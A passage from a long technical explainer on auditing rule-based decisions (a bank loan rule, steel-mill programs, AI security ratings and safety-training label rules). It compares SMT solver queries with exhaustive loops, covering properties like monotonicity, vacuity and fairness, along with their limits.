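The tool's other proofs still held after the repair, including a proof for all 174 programs that no pass takes a slab below its target thickness. That proof works by showing that every value on the mask is safe, so it is more a result about the mask than about the programs. It applies to a real mill only if the mill's software enforces the same mask. It also covers only runs that return a result. A division by zero would stop the program, and 45 percent of the programs contain unguarded divisions.

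### Comparing the formula with the program

When the solver returns sat, the auditor can run the counterexample on the real program. If the program also violates the property, the defect is real, even if the formula has other errors. If the program behaves correctly, the formula is wrong. Replaying the counterexamples for the 45 steel programs would have separated real violations from errors introduced by the translator. An unsat result gives no counterexample to replay, so this check can't catch false proofs.

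For those, the auditor can write the rule a second time, without the solver and without looking at the first version, and compare the two on every cell. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) did this for a set of labelling rules and found the same verdict and the same deciding rule in all 5,120 cases. Agreement on every cell rules out any slip that only one version contains, such as the one that lost the 820 applicants, but not a misreading that both share. If the bank's manual says "up to one missed payment" and the bank means "fewer than one", two careful people will both write *m* ≤ 1. Comparing the formula with the bank's program is a stronger check, because the program decides the loans. On a grid of 20,664 cells, it takes no more effort.

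The functions that Andrews and Zhang's agents copied have too many inputs for a complete comparison. Each copy had to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it, and a different agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16 percent of the interpreter. That many tests catch most careless copying, but they could miss a discrepancy on only a few inputs, like the one between 7.00 and 7.05 mm.

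Running the same query in a second solver protects against bugs in the solver. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026), which studies how online platforms could manipulate safety audits, ran all 15 of its queries in both Z3 and cvc5 and got the same answers. It would take two independent bugs to make both solvers wrong in the same way. But a second solver checks the same formula, so it too would have "proved" the thickness requirement for a controller that always returns 0.

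The bank could also avoid maintaining two versions by keeping the four lines in one table and using a generator to write both the program and the formula from it. A change to the table would then reach both. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) notes that AI is making formal models more valuable for this sort of reuse, as a reference for tests and as a source for generated code. The generator can still treat the two differently, for example by writing 16-bit numbers into the program and unbounded ones into the formula, and the program may no longer match the table once a programmer edits the generated code by hand.

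### Proofs about compiled programs

A more demanding remedy is to prove that the program and the formula agree, and to verify the proof with a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. The strongest version of this covers the compiled program, which is the machine instructions that the processor executes. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that nobody then has to assume the compiler is free of bugs.

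Until recently, such proofs were impractical for almost everyone. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would change this, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. The evidence since then supports him. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the firm Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), whereas verification has historically taken experts years.

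The proofs start from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many generated inputs and watch for crashes. For 239 of these test programs, Claude proved that every input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The size limit would hardly matter to the bank, since a loan application is a few kilobytes long, but other limits would. The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory on a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, which is not how most banks run their software. More importantly, a normal exit doesn't show that the result is right unless the test program contains an assertion about it. Without such an assertion, a loan program that approved everyone would pass as long as it didn't crash.

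A proof that the program makes the right decisions needs a precise description of those decisions, which people have to trust. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) proves security properties of the unmodified machine code of the messaging app Signal's protocol library. Agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a checker verified. The result depends on about 26,000 unproved lines, which contain the specifications and a model of how the processor behaves. The loan rule's specification would be four lines long, so nearly all of the unproved part would be the processor model, which many projects could share.

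The trusted parts do fail. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes reports running a verified version of the compression library zlib on many generated inputs and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. Compiled Lean programs rely on this supporting code, but the proof did not cover it. An Ethereum Foundation review of proofs about SP1, a virtual machine for blockchain applications, describes other trusted parts. The proofs assume that the core of the checker is correct, that the tool that extracted the definitions from the code made no mistakes, that the official description of the processor was translated faithfully, and that the contents of certain lookup tables are correct. An auditor of the loan rule could write a similar list, which would be more useful to the bank than just being told that the rule is "verified".

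### The version that runs

Claude also found bugs in some of the libraries and patched them before completing the proofs. Those proofs cover the patched code, so they give no guarantee to a company that still has the old version installed. Likewise, if the bank changes its program after the audit, the audit does not cover the new version.

The usual way to identify a version is a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file almost certainly produces a different hash. If the auditor publishes the hash of the audited program and the server stores the hash of the running program with every decision, the bank can show which version it used for a given application. But the hash has to cover everything that affects the outcome. Suppose the bank keeps the minimum income band in a settings file and a manager changes it from 6 to 5. The program file's hash stays the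 same, but applicants earning 2,600 euros start getting approved.

The same program with the same settings can give different results on a different platform. In Python 2, dividing one whole number by another rounds down, so `4200 / 500` is 8, but in Python 3 it is 8.4. If the bank's sorting code relied on the old behaviour, an upgrade would break line 2, which applies to new customers whose band equals 8 or 9. New customers with an income of 4,200 euros would now be in band 8.4, so line 2 would no longer apply to them. Line 3 would approve those with at most one missed payment, since 8.4 is more than 6. The bank would stop referring these applicants to a person even though its own code had not changed. Siboni and colleagues publish a lock file with the exact version of every software component because their results depend on the version of the simulator.

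*When Is RTL Better?* (2026), which evaluates methods for comparing computer chip designs, goes further. A program verifies the checksums of 53 files that must not change during the study. The study also records the evidence and the deciding rule for each comparison, and marks missing values, so that anyone can rebuild the decisions. A bank that kept similar records could run the audited formula on each day's applications and compare the results with its recorded decisions. This would reveal the fault at the first applicant with 4,200 euros after the Python upgrade, although the bank might already have paid out the loan by then.

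A system's settings can also fall outside the range that an audit covered. The steel audit assumed that the mill's limit on reducing a slab was between 20 and 50 mm per pass. When Siboni and colleagues ran all 174 programs on jobs outside the usual conditions, five runs crashed at a limit of 60 mm. All five used programs that the language model had written in a single session.

### When a person changes the outcome

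The loan rule refers applicants to staff in 5,740 cells, 28 percent of the grid. The rule does not decide those cases, so a proof about it does not establish who gets a loan in them. Staff may also be able to overturn the rule's refusals and approvals.

An auditor can include the staff in the formula without predicting what they will do. The formula gets an extra input, *s*, for the staff member's decision, and the solver may set it to approve or refuse as it likes:

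```
final = if outcome = refer then s else outcome
```

With this definition, the solver still proves that nobody with three or more missed payments gets a loan, because the rule refuses these applicants and *s* cannot change a refusal. If staff can overturn refusals as well, the solver returns a counterexample in which an applicant has three missed payments and the case worker approves the loan anyway. The bank then has to decide whether its requirement applies to the program's recommendation or to the loan itself. If it applies to the loan, the bank can block such overrides in the software, or it can give up the guarantee and review each override afterwards.

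### A correct rule and a wrong income

Suppose an applicant earns 1,800 euros a month and has never missed a payment. The payslip covers two months and shows 3,600 euros, which a clerk enters as the monthly income. The program sorts it into band 7, and line 3 approves the loan. The true income falls in band 3, so line 4 would have referred the case to a person. This can happen even when the formula matches the program, the server runs the audited version, and nobody has overridden anything. The bank may hold a valid proof that nobody with an income below 3,000 euros gets an automatic approval, but the proof applies to the income recorded in the database.

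The same applies to values from instruments and to values a language model reads from scanned documents. In the steel mill, the proof that no pass makes a slab too thin relies on the measured thickness. If the gauge shows 7.0 mm for a slab that is really 6.8 mm thick, a 2.0 mm pass leaves 4.8 mm. That is below the 5 mm target, and a mill cannot make a slab thicker. Siboni and colleagues tested their selected programs in the simulator with random measurement errors of up to 5 percent. All runs still reached the target, but with lower scores. This is reassuring about random errors, but it doesn't show what happens when a gauge always reads too high.

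An auditor can allow for limited recording errors by including both the true and the recorded income in the formula. If the recorded income is assumed to be at most 10 percent above the true one, the solver can prove that nobody who earns less than 2,700 euros is approved automatically, since their recorded income would be below 2,970 euros and approvals start at 3,000. For a true income of 2,800 euros, the solver finds a counterexample in which the recorded income is 3,000 and the applicant is approved. The proof does not cover the clerk's mistake, which doubled the income and so exceeded the 10 percent limit. To find out how often errors that large occur, the bank would have to compare a sample of its records with tax statements.

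## Which requirements the solver is asked to check

A solver can prove only properties that somebody wrote down. Six are common in audits of decision rules. In the formulas below, C₁(*x*) to Cₚ(*x*) are the conditions of the rule's *p* lines, and f(*x*) is the outcome for input *x*. The symbols ∧, ∨, ¬ and → mean "and", "or", "not" and "implies".

| Property | Formula | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
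| Totality | ∀x (C₁(x) ∨ … ∨ Cₚ(x)) | every input gets an outcome |
| Consistency | ∀x ¬(Cᵢ(x) ∧ Cⱼ(x)), for all lines i and j with different outcomes | no two lines conflict |
| No dead lines | ∃x (Cᵢ(x) ∧ ¬C₁(x) ∧ … ∧ ¬Cᵢ₋₁(x)), for every line i | each line decides at least one input |
| Monotonicity in income | ∀x, x′ (x′ has a higher income and is otherwise like x → f(x) ≤ f(x′)) | a higher income never worsens the outcome |
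| Equal treatment | ∀x, x′ (x and x′ differ only in a protected attribute → f(x) = f(x′)) | changing, say, only the age changes nothing |
| Equivalence | ∀x (f(x) = g(x)) | two versions f and g always agree |

For most of these requirements, the auditor sends the solver the negation and hopes for unsat. To check for dead lines, the auditor instead sends the formula unchanged, once per line, and hopes for sat, because the goal is to show that an example exists.

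### One applicant at a time

Line 4 makes the loan rule total, but the rule is not consistent as the table defines it, because lines with different outcomes overlap in 820 cells. The bank intends this overlap and applies the first line that fits. For a rule that relies on order, the useful check is whether the program returns the outcome of the first fitting line.

A line can also decide thousands of cells and still be unnecessary. Suppose the bank inserts a line before line 4 to refer everyone with two missed payments. The new line decides 3,280 cells, but line 4 would have referred the same applicants. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) calls a rule redundant if removing it leaves an equivalent set of rules. Two rules can each be redundant only while the other remains, so an auditor should delete them one at a time and repeat the check after each deletion.

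### Comparing two applicants

A counterexample to monotonicity is a pair of applicants who differ only in income, where the richer one fares worse. A formula with one set of inputs describes only one run of the rule, so the auditor adds a second income and applies the rule twice. Checking equal treatment requires a second copy of the protected attribute for the same reason. To check equivalence, the auditor applies the old and new versions of the rule to the same applicant.

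For monotonicity, the auditor must also rank the outcomes. With refuse below refer below approve, the query looks like this:

```
(declare-const b1 Int)         ; lower income band
(declare-const b2 Int)         ; higher income band
(declare-const m Int)          ; missed payments, same for both
(declare-const c Bool)         ; existing customer, same for both

(define-fun f ((b Int) (m Int) (c Bool)) Int
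  (ite (>= m 3) 0              ; 0 refuse
  (ite (and (or (= b 8) (= b 9)) (not c)) 1    ; 1 refer
  (ite (and (>= b 6) (<= m 1)) 2               ; 2 approve
       1))))

(assert (and (<= 0 b1) (< b1 b2) (<= b2 20) (<= 0 m 5)))
(assert (> (f b1 m c) (f b2 m c)))
(check-sat)
```

The two applicants share the variables `m` and `c`, so they can differ only in income. The solver returns sat. One counterexample is a new customer with no missed payments. The rule approves this customer in income band 7 but refers them to a person in band 8, so they would lose automatic approval if their income rose from 3,990 to 4,000 euros a month.

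The outcomes for applicants with at most one missed payment show where the problem lies:

| Income band | 0–5 | 6–7 | 8–9 | 10–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New customer | refer | approve | refer | approve |
| Existing customer | refer | approve | approve | approve |

Applicants with two missed payments always get a referral and those with three or more always get a refusal, so a higher income can't worsen their outcome. That leaves new customers with zero or one missed payment. Between adjacent income bands, their outcome worsens only from band 7 to band 8. With 82 ages and two values for missed payments, that makes 82 × 2 = 164 violations. If any two bands may be compared, the lower one can be 6 or 7 and the higher one 8 or 9, which gives four pairs of bands and 4 × 164 = 656 violations.

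Both counts are correct, so an audit that reports one should say which pairs it compared. Comparing adjacent bands is enough to find out whether the property holds, because if the outcome never drops from one band to the next, it can't drop over several.

When the auditor deletes line 2 and repeats the query, the solver returns unsat, but this doesn't establish that the bank should delete the line. Line 2 may be left over from an old product, or the bank may have found that forged payslips from new customers tend to show incomes between 4,000 and 5,000 euros. In the second case, the referral would be a deliberate check and monotonicity would be the wrong requirement. The solver would return the same result in both cases, because the formula doesn't include the reason for line 2. The bank could instead require that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. The original rule satisfies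 this requirement, since refusals depend only on missed payments.

The words "all else equal" matter as much as the ranking. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) defines individual monotonicity with every other input held fixed, as in the query above. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) also considers a stronger requirement, that a higher income must lead to a larger loan even if other attributes change. Few lenders would want that version, because it would stop the bank from refusing a high earner with five missed payments while approving someone in band 6 who has always paid on time.

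### Protected attributes and new versions

To check equal treatment by age, the auditor compares two applicants who differ only in age. The loan rule passes trivially because none of its conditions mention age. The same query on customer status fails because, in 328 cases, an existing customer is approved where an otherwise identical new customer is referred. The solver handles both columns in the same way, so someone who knows the law has to point out that age may be protected and customer status is not.

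An equivalence check is most useful when the bank changes its program. If *f* is the original rule and *g* is the rule without line 2, the query f(*x*) ≠ g(*x*) is satisfiable, and the two versions disagree in 328 cells. (Line 2 decided 492 cells, but in 164 of them the applicant has two missed payments, so line 4 refers them anyway.) The query can also be split by direction. The solver returns unsat when asked for an applicant whom only *f* approves, so nobody loses an approval, and sat when asked for one whom only *g* approves.

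*ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such two-way queries on optimisation problems, for example in logistics or production planning. A language model writes each problem twice, as mathematics and as program code. The solver looks for a plan that satisfies the mathematics but not the code, and then for the opposite. Two versions that allow no plan would pass both searches, so Zhang and colleagues check separately that each version allows at least one.

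Their results also show how little agreement proves about correctness. Over 3,034 problems and six sizes of language model, repair and selection raised the share of outputs whose mathematics and code matched from 43.2 to 88.2 percent, but only 40.2 percent both matched and gave the right answer. Two matching versions can, for instance, omit the same requirement from the original problem. If the bank checks a new release only against the previous one, it will miss any mistake carried over from that release.

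### An attack rating with 302 queries

Two audits from October 2026 check rules about AI systems for these properties. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) built a rule that rates how feasible it is to attack an AI system. An assessor scores security measures, such as access control or a limit on requests, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The rule combines these scores into a strength for each of 32 defences, also from 0 to 3. Each defence has mandatory measures and measures that can substitute for one another. Its strength is the score of the weakest mandatory measure or of the best substitute, whichever is lower.

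The rule then rates 54 attack techniques from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Each technique has core defences, which block the attack directly, and optional ones. The rule works down this list and returns the first level that fits:

- Level 3 (most feasible): some core defence is at 0.
- Level 2: some core defence is at 1, or some optional defence is at 0.
- Level 1: some core defence is at 2, or some optional defence is at 1.
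- Level 0: every core defence is at 3 and every optional defence is at 2 or 3.

Huang and colleagues checked four properties, and the solver found no counterexample to any of them:

| Property | Queries | What a counterexample would be |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | 86 | a strength or level outside 0 to 3 |
| Totality | 54 | scores for which no level fits |
| Ordered consistency | 108 | a returned level whose condition fails, or a higher level that also fits |
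| Monotonicity | 54 | a stronger measure that makes an attack more feasible |

Boundedness takes one query per defence and one per technique (32 + 54 = 86). Ordered consistency takes two per technique, because the returned level can be wrong in two ways. This requirement matters because the conditions for different levels can overlap. With a core defence at 2 and an optional one at 0, the conditions for levels 2 and 1 both hold, and the rule must return 2. Each query covers all permitted scores. The 15 measures that an outsider can check in a public code repository alone allow 4¹⁵ combinations, about 1.07 billion, and the monotonicity check compares pairs of them.

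Checking monotonicity is more useful than checking boundedness. The strengths are computed by taking minimums and maximums of numbers between 0 and 3, so only a coding error could put them outside that range. But if a stronger security measure could worsen a company's rating, the company would have a reason to weaken its security.

These checks do not show that the scores are right. When a second assessor scored the 15 measures for two projects, the two assessors agreed exactly in 60 percent of the 30 comparisons and differed by at most one level in 96.7 percent. In seven of the twelve disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other a higher score. Because a single core defence at 0 is enough to produce the maximum level, Huang and colleagues seem optimistic in considering such differences unlikely to dominate the results.

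The four properties also do not rule out a useless rating. Huang and colleagues tried a stricter version of the rule in which every measure is mandatory. All five projects then received level 3 for all 54 techniques, and simulated improvements to their security did not change any of these ratings. The stricter version is still monotone, because a minimum never falls when an input rises.

### Labels for safety training

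The other audit concerns rules that help train language models. Developers often train a model on pairs of responses to prefer the better one. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani use eight written rules to decide which response is better. A language model first labels each request and response with one of ten topics and nine yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the request asks for a specific method and whether the response is a refusal. The rules turn these labels into one of five verdicts, from "helpful compliance" down to "harmful compliance". The better response is the one with the higher verdict.

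Nine yes-or-no attributes have 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so the grid has 10 × 512 = 5,120 cases. Eight rules form 28 pairs. In three pairs, both rules give the same verdict, which leaves 25 that could conflict, and the solver proved for each that no case triggers both rules. It also showed that each rule, taken separately, applies in at least one case, but this is a weak measure of how much the rule contributes. The last rule, which accepts refusals on self-harm that point to sources of help, applies in 100 cases, but another rule already gives the same verdict in 96 of them, so deleting it would change the result in only four.

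Totality fails. In 476 cases no rule applies, and the system gives no verdict:

- 384 cases have a topic classed as "out of scope". Only one rule can apply to such a topic, and it requires a response that neither refuses nor provides substantive information. This is true of a quarter of the 512 combinations.
- 84 cases come from seven sensitive topics, with 12 each. The request has no educational, historical or fictional framing and doesn't ask how to do anything, and the response either refuses or answers.
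- 8 cases concern self-harm. They are the same 12 combinations minus the four refusals that the last rule accepts.

Lyu and Rahmani's second version of the rules, which does not use the solver, agrees on these 476 cases too.

Lyu and Rahmani warn against reading 476 out of 5,120 as a failure rate of 9.3 percent, because the counts describe the grid and do not estimate how often real responses fall into the gap. Some cases may never occur, and others may be very common. For example, "Why are some chemical reactions dangerous?" is an ordinary question, but by the study's own definitions it has a sensitive topic, no explicit framing and no request for a method, so it falls into the gap whether the model answers or refuses.

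The study's training data can't be used to estimate the rate either. Only 7 of its 836 distinct responses had no applicable rule, but Lyu and Rahmani had selected the responses from pairs that an earlier version of the labels could already rank. The rate also depends on which model fills in the attributes. When two other language models described the requests for the 465 pairs used in training, with the same rules and responses, 10 pairs lost their label with one model and 29 with the other because no rule applied.

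The attributes can also be wrong. Six people annotated 200 requests. Among those with a clear majority view and a usable description, the model matched the majority on whether a request asked for step-by-step instructions in only 76 percent. In all 43 errors, the model marked a request as asking for such instructions when the majority had not. For eight requests, all among the 22 harmful ones about self-harm, the model refused or offered support instead of producing a description, so the rules were never applied to them.

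### Properties that hold because nothing can break them

Suppose the bank wants every applicant aged 100 or over to get a referral, and the auditor checks this on the original grid, where ages run from 18 to 99. The solver returns unsat because the grid contains no applicants that old, so there can be no counterexample. It would also return unsat if the auditor checked that the bank approves all of these applicants, or that it refuses them all.

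Logicians call such a result vacuous. If the assumptions about the inputs, A, contradict each other, every property in the audit holds vacuously, as it does under a contradictory encoding.

Running the query on A alone, without the property, detects such a contradiction but not the problem with the ages, because the grid does contain applicants. For a property of the form "if T, then Q", the auditor should therefore also check that the solver returns sat for A ∧ T, which shows that some applicant can trigger the requirement. Here T is "aged 100 or over", and an unsat result shows that A allows no applicant that old. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces this check to work by Beer and colleagues in 2001 and notes that commercial model checkers, which search all behaviours of a system for violations, now include it as a standard step.

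*ESBMC-PLC* (2026), a study of programs for industrial controllers, applied the test to 207 properties and found two that were vacuous. One protected against a fault signal that the program could never set. The other concerned two pumps that were supposed to take turns, but the second pump never ran. Both results pointed to defects in the programs, yet an ordinary audit would have listed both properties as passed.

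Assumptions can also rule out too many inputs without contradicting each other. *FCP* (2026) describes a tool that checks hardware designs against several independent readings of the same written requirements. An earlier version pooled the assumptions from all the readings, and one assumption ruled out inputs that would have exposed errors. This caused the only false assurances that version gave. The tool now checks each property under only the assumptions from the same reading.

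### Behaviour that no requirement covers

A rule that refuses everybody is total, consistent and monotone in income, and it treats all ages alike. To exclude such a rule, the bank would need another requirement, such as one specifying which applicants must be approved.

*FCP* looks for such omissions with a method called mutation coverage. The tool makes small changes to the design and checks whether any property then fails. If none does, no requirement constrains the changed behaviour. For the loan rule, the auditor could lower the minimum band in line 3 from 6 to 5. If the bank's list contains only totality, equal treatment by age and the ban on approvals after three missed payments, all three still hold. The bank has not stated that low earners need a closer look, though this is presumably why line 3 has a minimum.

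The method can show that a requirement is missing, but someone at the bank has to decide whether the minimum should be 3,000 euros, 2,500 euros or an amount that depends on the size of the loan. If they choose a bad minimum, the solver will still prove that the program follows it.

### Fairness between groups

Equal treatment is a form of individual fairness, which requires similar outcomes for similar people. It compares pairs of applicants, so two copies of the inputs are enough. Group fairness compares rates. One common definition requires that

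P(approve | woman) / P(approve | man) > 1 − ε

where P is a probability and ε a small tolerance. The grid contains no such probabilities. Line 3 approves 22 percent of the cells, but the share of applicants it approves depends on how many people are in each cell.

Suppose the bank approves 60 percent of the men who apply and 45 percent of the women. The ratio is 0.75, which fails because a tolerance of 0.15 requires at least 0.85. If next year's applicants have different incomes and the rates are 60 and 54 percent, the ratio is 0.9 and the same rule passes. To check group fairness, the auditor therefore has to add a description of the population that gives the probability of each combination of inputs for men and for women.

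*FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool that does this. It takes a decision program and a population model, and uses an SMT solver to find regions of inputs with the relevant outcome. It adds up the probabilities of these regions to narrow the bounds on the ratio until it can prove the program fair or unfair. In one example, the program hires people who attended a top-five college or have enough experience relative to their college's rank. The program doesn't use ethnicity, but members of a minority in the population model tend to attend lower-ranked colleges, and the ratio falls below the required 0.9. When Albarghouthi and colleagues made the program give five times as much weight to experience, the tool proved it fair.

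They also tested 13 programs learned from income data, each with three population models. Within 15 minutes per problem, the tool settled 32 of the 39 and found 21 fair and 11 unfair. None of the decision trees uses a person's sex as an input, so all of them would pass an equal-treatment check on that attribute. Several were still unfair to women under the models in which sex was correlated with other inputs. The smallest tree, with four conditions, was fair when the model treated the inputs as independent and unfair under the other two.

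A failed group check is also harder to explain than a failed pair. In *Fairness as a Program Property*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) give the example of a program that accepts 40 percent of a minority and 70 percent of the majority, where no single applicant shows what went wrong. They suggest that a public agency could publish a population model, perhaps based on census data, for companies to test their programs against. The bank would then have to repeat the check whenever the agency updated the model, even if the bank's rule had not changed.

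## Visiting every cell or proving that no exception exists

An auditor can check a property with a loop over all cells, a single solver query, or a series of queries that lists every exception. All three methods cover the whole grid, but they return different kinds of results, and some become slow much sooner than others.

### The three procedures on the loan rule

The loop that checks the ban on approvals after three missed payments is a short Python program. The function `decide` stands for the bank's own code.

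```
visited = 0
for age in range(18, 100):
    for band in range(21):
        for missed in range(6):
            for customer in (True, False):
                visited = visited + 1
                outcome = decide(age, band, missed, customer)
                if missed >= 3 and outcome == "approve":
                    print(age, band, missed, customer)
print(visited)
```

The program should print only 20,664, the number of cells visited. Printing this count helps catch a common mistake. In Python, `range(18, 100)` runs from 18 to 99, so a programmer who writes `range(18, 99)` leaves out everyone aged 99. The loop then visits only 20,412 cells and finds no exception, which would look like a pass without the count.

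Checking monotonicity in income takes more work because it requires comparing two applicants. The 21 income bands form 210 pairs, and the other inputs have 82 × 6 × 2 = 984 combinations, which makes 206,640 pairs of cells. The auditor can run the rule once per cell, store the outcomes and compare them for each pair. A laptop does this in well under a second.

The symbolic check needs one query for either property. For monotonicity it returns a single exception, such as the new customer who loses automatic approval by moving from band 7 to band 8. To list the others, the auditor adds a constraint that excludes this pair, and repeats the query:

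```
(assert (not (and (= b1 7) (= b2 8) (= m 0) (not c))))
(check-sat)
```

The formula for monotonicity leaves out age, so it has only eight solutions (four pairs of bands, each with zero or one missed payment). The ninth query returns unsat, which proves that the list is complete. If the formula included age, each of the eight would appear once for every age, and the auditor would need 657 queries to list 656 exceptions.

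| Procedure | Ban on approvals after three missed payments | Monotonicity, with age in the formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 20,664 runs of the rule | 20,664 runs, 206,640 comparisons | every exception |
| Single query | 1 query | 1 query | a proof or one exception |
| Listing | 1 query | 657 queries | every exception, with a proof that there are no more |

Solvers can shorten such lists automatically. *Exploiting Partial-Assignment Enumeration in Optimization Modulo Theories* (2025) describes a simple method that drops conditions from a solution one at a time, as long as the remaining ones still guarantee that the formula is true. A solution that leaves *k* yes-or-no conditions open stands for 2ᵏ complete ones.

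Without such shortcuts, solvers handle long lists of solutions poorly. In *Target counting with Presburger constraints and its application in sensor networks*, Linker and Sevegnani (2019) used Z3 to list every way of placing people in an area that would explain the counts from overlapping sensors, excluding each solution once it was found. One layout had 46,400 solutions and took 38.7 seconds. Another had about twice as many (about 91,000) and took nearly eight times as long (around 300 seconds). Above 170,000 solutions, Z3 ran out of memory.

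The exact limit applies to a 2019 set-up, and a current Z3 with more memory may get further. But the solver still slows down because it has to consider every added constraint whenever it works out the consequences of a guess, as *Disjoint Projected Enumeration for SAT and SMT without Blocking Clauses* (2024) explains. *Extending CDCL-based Model Enumeration with Weights* (2026) measured the effect by comparing two versions of a program that lists solutions. On 525 random problems with a limit of ten minutes each, the version that accumulates such constraints finished 356, and the version that avoids them finished 450. A loop avoids this slowdown because it can write each exception to a file and move on.

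### How a solver rules out many cells together

A solver can settle a query about thousands of cells in a few steps because it works with conditions instead of individual cells. Suppose the bank bans approvals after two or more missed payments, and the auditor asks the solver to find an exception. The solver replaces each comparison with a letter that is either true or false, such as P for "*m* ≥ 2", Q for "*m* ≤ 1" and R for "*b* ≥ 6". An exception requires P, because the applicant must have missed at least two payments. It also requires Q and R, because only line 3 approves anyone and those are its conditions.

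The Boolean part of the search treats P and Q as letters that can both be true, so it accepts the combination. A separate arithmetic component then checks the comparisons they stand for and finds that no number is both at least 2 and at most 1. The solver adds "not both P and Q" as a constraint, which leaves the Boolean search with no combinations, so the result is unsat. The constraint doesn't involve age, income or customer status, so this one constraint rules out all 13,776 cells with two or more missed payments.

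Larger formulas require guesses. The solver sets a letter to true or false, works out what follows and guesses again until it reaches a contradiction. It then traces the contradiction back to the guesses that caused it and adds a constraint that forbids that combination. If only three of forty guesses caused the contradiction, the constraint rules out those three with all 2³⁷ (about 137 billion) settings of the other 37 letters.

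Nothing guarantees that contradictions have such small causes. The satisfiability problem is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time on some formulas. According to Amazon Science's *Amazon Scholar solves century-old problem with automated reasoning*, one can devise problems that all the world's computers could not solve within the lifetime of the universe. In the worst case, each additional yes-or-no input can double the work, as it does for a loop.

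The type of arithmetic also matters. Linker and Sevegnani's formulas contained only sums of whole numbers, for which Z3 has specialised methods. When they tried to draw random solutions instead of listing them all, they had to add multiplication and remainders. Z3 then took about 16 minutes to find 200 random solutions for one simple layout, whereas with the original formulas it had listed all of that layout's nearly 9,500 solutions in about 5 seconds. No algorithm can decide every formula that multiplies unknown whole numbers with no upper limit.

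Counting solutions is harder still. An access policy might list a hundred conditions and grant any request that meets at least one of them. Finding one permitted request only requires satisfying a single condition, but counting all of them requires accounting for the overlaps between conditions, and no known method does this quickly for every policy. Computer scientists call this class of counting problems #P. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical example from Amazon, whose policy checker, Zelkova, treats a policy as public if, among other conditions, it admits more than a certain number of internet addresses. For the loan rule, the loop gives the count without a separate computation.

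### Two audits that needed only a loop

Loops remain practical on grids much larger than the bank's. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, examined systems in which a learned model decides on access requests but a fixed list of prohibitions overrides it. A person writes the prohibitions from the prose policy. A prohibition is wrong if it blocks a request that the policy's formal rules permit.

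A 2014 laptop built the table of all 600,000 possible requests for a document-sharing system's policy in under half a second. It then checked 55 prohibitions for five different policies in about 0.1 seconds, without a solver. One of the researchers had faithfully copied 23 prohibitions from explicit restrictions in the prose, and 16 of them blocked permitted requests. For example, one policy reserves invoices for the sales department, but a later rule lets auditors read them. Three language models given the same task made this kind of mistake in 63 of 109 cases. Without the check, the four sets of prohibitions would have blocked between 16 and 78 percent of the requests permitted by the two policies that contain explicit restrictions.

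Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, used a loop to test a program that decides whether one AI agent may have another unlock a front door. The program checks seven conditions, including whether the requesting agent holds a valid permission, whether a sensor has detected the resident within the last 30 seconds, and whether the house is in vacation mode. For each condition, Zhan and colleagues chose one to three acceptable values and two to six unacceptable ones, and the loop tested all 378,000 combinations. The program admitted exactly the 54 that satisfied every condition, and correctly reported which conditions each of the others failed.

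The unacceptable values included missing fields, text that looked almost right, and a sensor reading exactly 30 seconds old. An auditor who writes a formula by hand could easily overlook such cases, for instance by declaring a field as a number when the program may receive text. The loop avoids this risk because it runs the program itself. However, the 378,000 states cover only some of the unlimited number of texts the program could receive. The result extends to other texts only if the program treats them like one of the tested values.

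Zhan and colleagues also tested their checks on eight deliberately faulty versions of the program, including one that accepted readings dated in the future. Every faulty version failed at least one check. Running all of this and comparing the program with a second implementation on 200,000 random states took a few seconds.

For grids of this size, a solver mostly adds another program to trust. It can also be slower than working through the data directly. *Table-based Quantifier Elimination* (2026) reports two problems of size 200,000 that neither Z3 nor cvc5 solved within a minute. When a separate program worked through the tables first, the same solvers finished in 0.6 to 2.7 seconds.

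### Large ranges, sums and text

A solver becomes useful when the inputs have wide ranges. Suppose the loan rule used income in whole euros, from 0 to 100,000, instead of 21 bands. Checking monotonicity would then mean comparing about 4.9 trillion pairs, which would take nearly six days at ten million comparisons a second. The solver's query would hardly change, because it depends on the conditions in the rule and not on the number of possible incomes. But an auditor could still use a loop by comparing only neighbouring incomes, as with the bands, which leaves about 98 million pairs.

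Sums are harder to handle this way. Suppose the bank asks for the repayments on up to ten existing loans, each between 0 and 1,000 euros a month, and refuses anyone whose repayments add up to more than 30 percent of income. The ten amounts alone have about 10³⁰ combinations. A solver can still prove that a higher repayment never improves the outcome, since a sum grows when one of its terms grows. An auditor could instead loop over the 10,001 possible totals, but would first have to establish that the program uses the ten amounts only to compute their total.

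Huang and colleagues checked an attack rating for monotonicity, a property defined over pairs of inputs. Fifteen of the rating's security measures alone allow about 1.07 billion combinations, but the solver needed only 54 queries to check monotonicity for all the attack techniques.

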